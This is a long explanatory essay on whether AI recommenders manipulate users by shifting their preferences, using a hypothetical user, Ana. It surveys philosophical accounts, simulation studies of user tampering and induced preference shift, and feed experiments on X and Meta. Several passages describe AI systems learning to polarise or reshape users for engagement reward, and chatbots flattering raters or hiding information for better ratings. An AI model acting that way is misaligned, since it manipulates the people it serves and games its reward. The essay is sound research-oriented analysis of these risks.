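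How manipulative Ana's feed is under this definition depends on whether we examine a single feature, a single video or the whole sequence. Autoplay gives her little chance to reflect, while a careful twenty-minute video on index funds gives her plenty. But she could think hard about every video without ever thinking about the sequence, so the definition is much more useful for slow preference change when applied to the two years as a whole.

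Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" rests on an unstated value judgement about how much reflection people are owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation in a 2025 book and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. That is a reasonable approach to law, but someone still has to decide whether those forms include a feed that nobody meant to be manipulative.

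### Can the software supply the intent?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines cases where a system behaves manipulatively though its designers never meant it to. The paper describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but doesn't settle on a single definition. Each feature can be checked against Ana's feed.

| Feature | What it means | Ana's feed |
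|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people improves the system's score in training | Present if keen traders watch for longer and the training rewards later viewing |
| Intent | The system changes people systematically, through something like planning | Unknown without tests on the system |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Largely present |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been | Disputed, since Ana likes her new life |

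They use "intent" to separate a system that reliably acts on an incentive from one that does something manipulative by chance. They don't mean that software has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for it. One proposal they discuss is to check whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, engineers could simulate users whose interest in trading never leads to longer viewing, retrain the feed on them, and see whether it still pushed trading clips.

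The incentive depends heavily on the period over which the system's results are measured in training. If the software is trained only to predict whether Ana will watch the next clip, what she will care about next year doesn't affect its score, and her new tastes are a side effect. If the training rewards her total viewing over many months, turning her into a keen trader could be part of how the system earns a high score. The boundary is less clear in practice because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, companies repeatedly retrain and adjust even systems built for short-term results, and may end up keeping the versions whose long-term effects are most profitable.

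This difference also matters for a proposal by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, which Graff discusses in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025). On their view, an influence is manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to affect people in that way. Graff gives the example of Alice, who feels left out after scrolling through photos of her friends' parties. If a friend happens to invite her to a concert at that moment, he isn't manipulating her, because he would have sent the message anyway. But if the feed shows her a concert advert then because people who feel left out tend to click, her state helps to explain why she sees it.

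Ana's feed showed her trading clips because they kept her watching, so it may have manipulated her into watching. It manipulated her into caring about trading only if her coming to care also helps explain why the feed kept showing her the clips. Nobody can tell this from her feed, and Graff notes that it is often impossible to explain what complex learning systems produce.

### Carelessness instead of intent

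Graff doubts that the search for intent will succeed. A company's public statements are too carefully managed to reveal its intentions. Each employee may truthfully deny having foreseen the outcome, and it is highly controversial whether algorithms have intentions. He suggests setting aside the word "manipulation" and calling online influence wrongful, at least presumptively, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, which makes the wrong a kind of negligence.

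According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get others to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. The encyclopedia mentions a similar possible view of software, that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

Negligence seems to fit Ana's case best. The engineers intended people to watch for longer, and they let software find the means without checking what else it did to users. Timing also matters under this view. The first company to build such a feed might honestly say that nobody could have known its effects, but a company that builds one after years of published warnings has a much weaker excuse, and choosing not to measure users' interests doesn't help it. The weakness of Graff's view is that almost any influence carries some risk to autonomy, and he doesn't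 claim to offer clear-cut criteria for how much is too much.

In 2022, Claire Benn and Seth Lazar moved further from the focus on an individual manipulator. They use the term "automated influence" for AI that analyses people's data and targets them with interventions to shape their behaviour, whether or not the influence is hidden. They think the most serious objections concern the social structure this creates, more than any one user's dealings with a company. For example, data from a fifth of users may be enough for a model to guess sensitive facts about everyone else, so Ana would gain little by refusing to share hers. On this view, a feed that shifts the interests of millions is troubling because of the power it gives its owner, even if the owner didn't plan the shift. This explains why the public might object, but it doesn't give Ana a special claim of her own.

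Showing that a feed manipulated a user would not prove that her new desires aren't her own. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be successfully manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Some researchers start from the change in the person instead of the manipulator. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. To tell them apart, they use "preference-change preferences", which are people's preferences about how their preferences are formed. Drawing on Colburn's work on covert influence, they count learning and deliberate character planning as acceptable, and induced addiction as unacceptable.

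This makes the engineers' state of mind less important. Ana might object to any process, planned or not, that changes her without regard to whether it is good for her. She might also welcome being changed, like the person Carroll and colleagues mention who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. But few people have a settled view about how software should affect their tastes and, as with Christman's test, the feed may have shaped Ana's view at 36.

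Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, asks how much control people have while the change is under way. She compares three people who come to love jazz:

- One suspects that he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he hears it.
- Another joins a cult that instils a love of jazz with drugs and psychological pressure.
- The third watches whatever jazz videos a recommender serves up, and within weeks is obsessed.

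The new taste is the same in all three cases, so any difference in legitimacy must come from the process that produced it. Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines its course and can slow, stop or redirect it. She finds the concert-goer's change largely legitimate and the cult member's largely illegitimate, and thinks the recommender case has elements of both.

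Ana's case is closest to that of the person with the recommender. Using Ammann's criterion, an investigator could check whether the trading clips stopped and stayed away after Ana pressed "not interested" on one, and whether she could easily have found out after six months that her feed had drifted. Neither check requires proving intent or deciding whether trading shares is a good way to live. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that AI systems should not block legitimate change either.

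But a stop button doesn't protect Ana once the process has removed her wish to press it.

### Teachers, advertisers, friends and therapists

Any account that condemns Ana's feed also has to give sensible answers about the other ways in which people change one another.

Schools set out to change what pupils care about. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Small children can't leave school or redirect their lessons, so Ammann's criterion, applied strictly, would count against compulsory schooling. A defender could reply that good schooling gives pupils more control over their later development. That reply is persuasive when a school teaches children to read, but less so when it trains them never to question it.

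In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer targeted by advertising to a man assailed by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes opposing work by Robert Arrington, who argued that advertising very seldom undermines autonomy, and Michael Phillips, who gathered evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. An ordinary advert is open about its purpose, so it isn't manipulative if manipulation must be hidden, though it usually is by Klenk's test. People know to discount an advert, whereas nothing warned Ana to discount her feed's choice of clips. That is one possible reason to condemn a feed that creates wants by accident while tolerating adverts that create them deliberately.

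A friend might flatter Ana into joining a choir without mentioning that the choir is short of altos. The flattery is personal, partly hidden and self-interested, but most people wouldn't mind it. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common in human relationships and often benign, and uses courtship as her main example.

A therapist may try to change what a client wants far more deliberately than any engineer tried to change Ana. This is usually acceptable because the client asked for it and can end it. There are exceptions to the freedom to stop, since a patient might ask an addiction clinic to ignore her if she begs to leave in the first week.

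Teachers, advertisers and therapists all intend to change people, while Ana's engineers did not. Intent therefore can't be what makes changing someone's preferences wrong, though it may make a wrongful change worse.

### Is there a line at all?

A sceptic will say that these cases differ from AI influence only in degree. All of them change people partly without their noticing, often for someone else's benefit. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and isn't typically bad. The sceptic can add that a feed has to put something at the top, so it will influence people whatever its owner does.

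Defenders of nudges similarly argue that some influence is inevitable, and the encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't permit a man to shove his rival for a job out of the door. The example doesn't fully fit Ana's feed, because nobody meant to manipulate her. The company that runs the feed is more like a railway that sells as many tickets as it can and never checks whether people are falling onto the track. The railway can still be at fault for how much jostling there is, even though some is inevitable.

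Critics of AI influence also point to its scale. Susser and colleagues emphasise that a feed can affect millions of people, while a persuasive friend affects a handful. Scale increases the total harm, though it doesn't change the kind of influence the feed has on Ana herself. It also weakens the excuse that nobody noticed, because a company with millions of users can run experiments that no friend could.

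Personalisation is another difference, though friends and therapists also tailor what they say, and often know the person far better. Susser and colleagues say close targeting makes manipulation more worrying, but they don't make it part of the definition. Personalisation also makes oversight harder. Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, warns that companies may generate so many individual versions of a product that they can't feasibly monitor or recover them all. If every user sees something different, it is also hard to say how a "reasonable person" would have reacted.

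The most important difference seems to be that influence between friends runs both ways. A friend who talks Ana into joining the choir can see that she is miserable there, hear her complain, and be persuaded that it was a bad idea. Ana can also change what the friend wants. Her feed responded mainly to how long she watched, which could rise whether she was happy or not. She had no one who would notice if the change was bad for her and had a reason to care. Books and television can't respond to her complaints either, but they don't keep adjusting to hold one particular person's attention.

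None of this gives a precise line between manipulation and other influence, and drawing one carelessly can do harm. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's worry that experts call a practice manipulative when they think the resulting choices too irrational to explain any other way, which can become a way of overruling people with less status. Someone who says that Ana would never have taken up trading without manipulation may simply disapprove of trading. One check is to imagine that the same feed had led her to astronomy by the same steps. If the objection disappears, it was to trading itself rather than to how the feed led her there.

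## A simulated recommender that learns to change its users

The company behind Ana's feed wanted viewing time, and none of its engineers intended to change what she cared about. But if a system's reward depends on what a user does over many months, changing the user may be the best way to increase that reward. Computer scientists call this an incentive to shift preferences. They have studied it mostly with simulated users, whose tastes a researcher can set, change and measure exactly.

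### Ten rounds of calm or outrage

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per round for ten rounds, and each item is either calm or outraged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user's enjoyment is at first 0.6 for calm items and 0.5 for outraged ones. Each outraged item shown raises the user's enjoyment of outraged items by 0.1, up to 0.9, while enjoyment of calm items stays the same. The recommender's reward in each round is the user's enjoyment of the item shown.

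Ten calm items earn 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. Ten outrage items earn more:

0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (6 × 0.9) = 8.0

A system that maximises the ten-round total therefore shows only outrage, although the user initially preferred calm. Outrage scores 0.1 less than calm in the first round, but its running total has caught up by the end of the third. From the fifth round on, it scores 0.3 more per round than calm would. The software can find this strategy by trial and error, without any concept of persuasion, because runs of outrage end with higher totals.

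Whether the user has gained depends on which tastes do the judging.

| Tastes used to judge | Ten calm items | Ten outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first tastes | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The user's tastes in each round | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| The user's last tastes, after ten outrage items | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The outrage feed made the user worse off by 1.0 when judged by the user's original tastes, but better off by 3.0 when judged by the user's final tastes. The user in round ten would sincerely agree that the feed had been an improvement. Parfit's nobleman and his older self disagree in the same way.

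### A learner that polarises first and satisfies later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They note that Facebook and other large platforms had already begun to use it.

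The simulated feed recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users started with a set chance of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, began at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the other two. Whenever partisan users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 0.75. This rule greatly simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

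The algorithm earned reward for clicks and had no direct access to the users' tastes. With left-wing users it settled on a strategy in three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed which kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, though these got few clicks.
3. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

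It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's tastes did not respond to the posts in any useful way, and the algorithm just showed that user what they already liked. The three stages also appeared with users it had not been trained on.

The algorithm dropped the strategy for the centrist, on whom it had no effect, which is good evidence that the algorithm was exploiting its effect on the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this kind of comparison to define "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

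Tampering added little reward, however. A crude system that showed random posts for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a much less manipulative one was about as good. The result could also reassure a regulator, since it suggests that a company in this small simulated world could give up tampering and lose little reward.

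### Predicting the shift and penalising it

To avoid such effects, a company would need to predict them before releasing a feed and decide which shifts are too large. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to do both in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

The simulation represented tastes as directions on a circle and began with a group of users whose tastes were near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, as in an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues.

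The researchers then compared a short-horizon recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one. They scored each user's choices by the user's current tastes, initial tastes, and "natural" tastes, which are those the user would have developed with a random feed, used as a stand-in for having no recommender. They also trained another long-horizon recommender with a penalty for content that scored badly by the initial or natural tastes.

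| Tastes used to score | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' tastes into one narrow range. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-horizon recommender moved their tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

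The penalised system has by far the best total, but its training goal combined the same three scores with equal weight. The result shows that the penalty works as designed, but is weaker evidence that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 percent, which would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising.

Real companies cannot read users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer tastes from past menus and choices, and to predict how they would change under an unreleased recommender. The model ranked penalised and unpenalised systems in the right order, but it overrated the worst one, an unpenalised system, predicting a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A regulator relying on such a forecast could tell which of two feeds was worse and still badly underestimate the harm.

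### What simulated users leave out

In each of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and they warn that not all real settings are like that. The results show what a learning algorithm does if people's tastes can be changed in a certain way, but they don't measure how changeable people are.

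The ten-round example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the liking for outrage levelled off at 0.6 instead of 0.9, ten outrage items would earn 5.9 and the system would keep showing calm items. Nobody has measured where Ana's liking would level off, and she might also have tired of trading clips after a month.

A simulated preference is also much simpler than a real one. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and their experiment represents all of these as a chance of clicking. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model describes what drives behaviour in the moment and is poorly suited to long-term preferences. If a simulated Ana clicked on more trading clips, the simulation could not show whether she had changed her mind about the odds or come to admire traders. Finding out which happens, and how often, requires experiments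 on real users.

One advantage of simulation over any study of real people is that a researcher can run the same user twice, once with the feed and once without, and so know the baseline exactly.

### Why a shorter horizon is not a full cure

Rewarding the system only for the next click removes its incentive to change the user, but the user can still change. In the ten-round example, this system starts by choosing calm, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. But if two outrage items slip in early, perhaps because the company tries out new content on everyone, the user's liking for outrage rises to 0.7. From then on, the system shows outrage, which keeps the change going.

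Some harmful influence is also rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait every time, whereas one with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

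However, longer horizons make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that counts enjoyment as it happens will make the change whenever the horizon is long enough. The ten-round example has more than two sets of tastes but works similarly, and changing the user yields more total reward over any horizon longer than three rounds.

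It is also hard to ensure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which software repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next step. Software that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

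The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, but in large populations many of them now cooperated. One reason is that selection depended on results over a longer period than the learners' own training did. Learners that happened to have cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the researchers compared scores, so they were more likely to survive.

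Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy news feed. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top story became less likely to return. Adding the selection process made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation was designed to make interests drift, so the finding is that selection increased the drift. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that the problem may grow as systems improve.

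Companies can unintentionally create such a selection process by keeping whichever version of a feed brings back the most users. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the game but not in the news feed.

### Whose tastes should the system serve?

If no choice of horizon removes the problem, designers might change what the system is trying to maximise. Standard reinforcement learning describes a situation as a state s, in which the system takes an action a and receives a reward from a fixed formula R. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the situation and the person:

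(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here T gives the probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state. The reward formula now depends on θ as well, so the total to maximise becomes

U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and someone has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If each exposure is judged by Bob's tastes at the time, exposing him is worth it from the third step on. No strategy is best by both his original tastes and his new ones, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

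We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the ten-round example were about opera instead of outrage, it could describe a good music teacher.

They compare eight possible objectives. The third column below applies each to the ten-round example, assuming the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the feed.

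| Objective | Tastes that do the judging | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Outrage | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Outrage | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Calm | Can lock in old tastes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Calm | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
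| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Calm | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Calm | Can still favour clickbait, and performs worse |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to decide which tastes are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Depends on the baseline | Often allows only inaction |

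Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come closest to real-time reward. Final reward resembles the common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore earn a good rating by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

Optimizing for initial reward can harm users, even though a system that ignores later tastes would seem to gain nothing by changing them. A therapy chatbot that served a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving people's initial tastes can even require changing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition coaxes him into poetry.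 He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because it considers only his earlier preferences.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own approach, ParetoUD. It accepts a strategy only if the strategy is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. From the strategies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better by some of those tastes and worse by none. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

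In the ten-round example, whether a feed passes ParetoUD depends on what "no system" means. If the alternative is a blank screen worth nothing to anyone, both feeds pass, and ParetoUD can't choose between them because the user's first tastes favour calm and the last favour outrage. If the alternative is a calm feed, a feed with even one outrage item fails, because that item scores 0.1 lower by the user's first tastes than the calm item it replaces.

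These counterexamples show that each objective is unsafe in some settings, but it may still be acceptable in others. Serving initial tastes, for example, may be fine for a shopping assistant that someone uses for ten minutes. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, since doing nothing always passes its test. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, accepts that AI systems will influence people and sets limits on how. A system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, within five constraints:

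- **Inner coherence:** it should not set a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person at the end of the period should not reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences should stay within set distances of a baseline, both at each moment and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not grow.
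- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system's estimate of what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

The constraints would give different results in Ana's case. Epistemic integrity would count against a feed that gave her a false idea of how many traders make money. Reflective endorsement would not help her, because it depends on the judgment of the later Ana, who is happy. It would also allow the outrage feed, which scores 9.0 by the user's final tastes. Bounded influence would therefore have to provide most of the protection against a slow change that the user comes to like.

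That constraint needs a baseline, a way to measure distance and a maximum. Kanwal and Tran specify none of the three and report no experiments. They argue that requirements should scale with a system's influence, so an app that people use briefly might need no such modelling.

Their model also separates the algorithm's actions from the way designers present them. In Ana's case, choosing a trading clip would be an action, while autoplay would be part of the presentation. This distinction could help an investigator work out who caused a change, because a company might fix its ranking software but keep a design that has the same effect.

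### Can preference satisfaction justify a recommender?

All these proposals need some account of what makes a user better off. The usual one is that recommenders estimate people's preferences and help to satisfy them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

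Current practice gives them some support. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that the dominant measures treat users' behaviour as the truth about their satisfaction. It also cites Dokoupil and Peska's finding that users' ideas of a recommender's goal differ substantially from what it optimises. The system in the ten-round example would score very well on the usual measures. Its designers could truthfully say that it satisfied the user's preferences better than a calm feed would have, but that wouldn't show that the user was better off.

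Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme to give recommenders a better foundation, rather than concluding that recommenders can't be justified. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* suggests that such a foundation might cover whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the system.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, would have to meet the standards of a good assistant. A feed might have to meet some of the standards of a good librarian, who can introduce readers to new interests but shouldn't do so just to keep them in the library.

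But people disagree about such standards, and relying on preferences was attractive because it avoided settling the disagreement. A defender of recommenders could add that a user's clicks, however imperfect, are the user's own, while a list of worthy content is someone else's. This is a good defence of software that helps someone find a song for the evening, but a weaker one of Ana's feed, which after two years may have helped to form the tastes it satisfies.

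## Experiments on social media feeds, and why slow change is hard to measure

To find out how easily real people change, researchers have to alter their feeds. The largest experiments of this kind measured views about parties and policies, not friendship or status, so they bear on Ana's case only indirectly.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study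 the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's views in a conservative direction. On an index of attitudes to policy and current news, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of it. Among those who switched, 25 percent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed.

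Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The group that had it switched off was about three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

The accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who were new to it began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that a chronological feed would then have shown these people 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched, so going back to the old setting would not have restored their old feed.

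Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from the rest, for instance in how much they like to be in control. The researchers could not adjust for personality, though the results held up when they adjusted for age, education and similar traits.

If the first explanation is right, Ana would still follow the same traders even if a regulator ordered the company to switch off her algorithm after two years.

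The study measured which accounts people chose to follow, as well as their views on the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, which are largely beliefs and judgements. The closest thing to a preference was a ranking of policy areas by priority, which moved by 0.11 SD. But someone who sees many posts about crime may rank it higher only because she now believes there is more of it, which would be a changed belief on Arlen and Kornhauser's strict definition. The researchers did not measure values. Party identification and hostility to the other party, which come closer to a lasting commitment, did not move. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

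### Turning hostility up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did find a change in hostility after only a week. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four of them.

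The 1,256 participants used their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds, added extra flagged posts to others, and left the control groups' feeds unchanged. Participants then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

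Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which suggests that people can change a little without knowing why. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

Warmth towards a group of people is a kind of liking, so this experiment came closer to measuring preferences than beliefs. Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values before the experiment but not afterwards, so they did not test whether those values changed. Their last measurement was the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the warmth lasted a month.

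This result is compatible with the longer X study, which found no effect on hostility. The extension removed about 90 percent of the flagged posts from people's feeds, while X's algorithm changed the political mix by a few percentage points.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The best-known experiments are a series of trials that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked on with outside academics around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

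Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54 to 36 percent in a trial with 23,377 users that also lasted three months. The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main outcomes, which included hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

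Later papers from the project found the same. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed about 70 percent of the posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation and found no measurable effects on beliefs or attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political ads for six weeks, in trials with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation. These trials measured beliefs, attitudes and some choices, but were not designed to measure what people think is worth wanting.

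These results challenge the view that feeds easily change people. Nyhan and colleagues offer some explanations that count against that view: politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and persuasion is hard. They also point out that they reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect. The X study gives some support to the idea that removing an influence does not simply reverse the effect of adding it.

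Some of the trials also changed users' feeds very little. In the misinformation trial, Facebook users lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day, according to the University of Technology Sydney commentary *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

Claims of large effects need the same scrutiny. Scholars often cite a 2018 experiment, in which economists paid people to leave Facebook for a month, as showing that Facebook increases polarisation. In a blog post on the Meta trials, Tom Cunningham (2023) examined how the economists had measured polarisation. The item that changed most asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party or the other. This measures what people had been reading rather than what they had come to want. Without that item, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant.

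### How many people it takes to see a small change

Suppose Ana's feed raises the weight that its users give to status by 0.02 SD a month. To detect this, a researcher could survey two equal groups after a month, one with the feed and one without. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual limit of a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 percent power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For d = 0.02, the answer is 39,200 people per group. For an effect of 0.12, it is about 1,090.

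Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for the answers people gave before the experiment, because much of the difference between people's answers already existed then. Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations on hostility to the other party with fewer than 12,000 people in each group. Few teams could recruit that many without a platform's help.

A shift of 0.02 SD after one month is too small to matter by itself, but it could matter depending on what happens in later months. The table shows three possibilities, all with the same first month.

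| Months of use | Shifts add up without fading | A fifth of the total fades each month | Nothing more happens after the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If none of the effect fades, two years of use would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 68th percentile in how much she cares about status. If a fifth fades each month, the effect levels off at 0.10 standard deviations, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain of 0.02, and she would reach only the 54th percentile. A one-month trial can't distinguish these outcomes, however many people take part.

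A longer trial can tell the first two columns apart with far fewer people. After three months, they differ by only 0.011 SD, and detecting that difference would take about 125,000 people per group. After a year, they differ by 0.15 SD, and about 730 per group would be enough. For measuring slow change, including in trials of chatbots, following fewer people for a long time is more useful than recruiting a huge number for a short trial.

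Cunningham made a similar argument about the 2020 trials. On average, participants answered the questions on hostility about six weeks into the changes to their feeds, and the three main trials found effects of less than 0.03 SD. He guessed that the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times what such trials would measure, because they changed only part of a participant's feed for a short time and left other people's feeds alone. A measured effect of 0.03 SD could then mean a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, compared with a rise of about 1.1 SD in hostility between US parties over 40 years.

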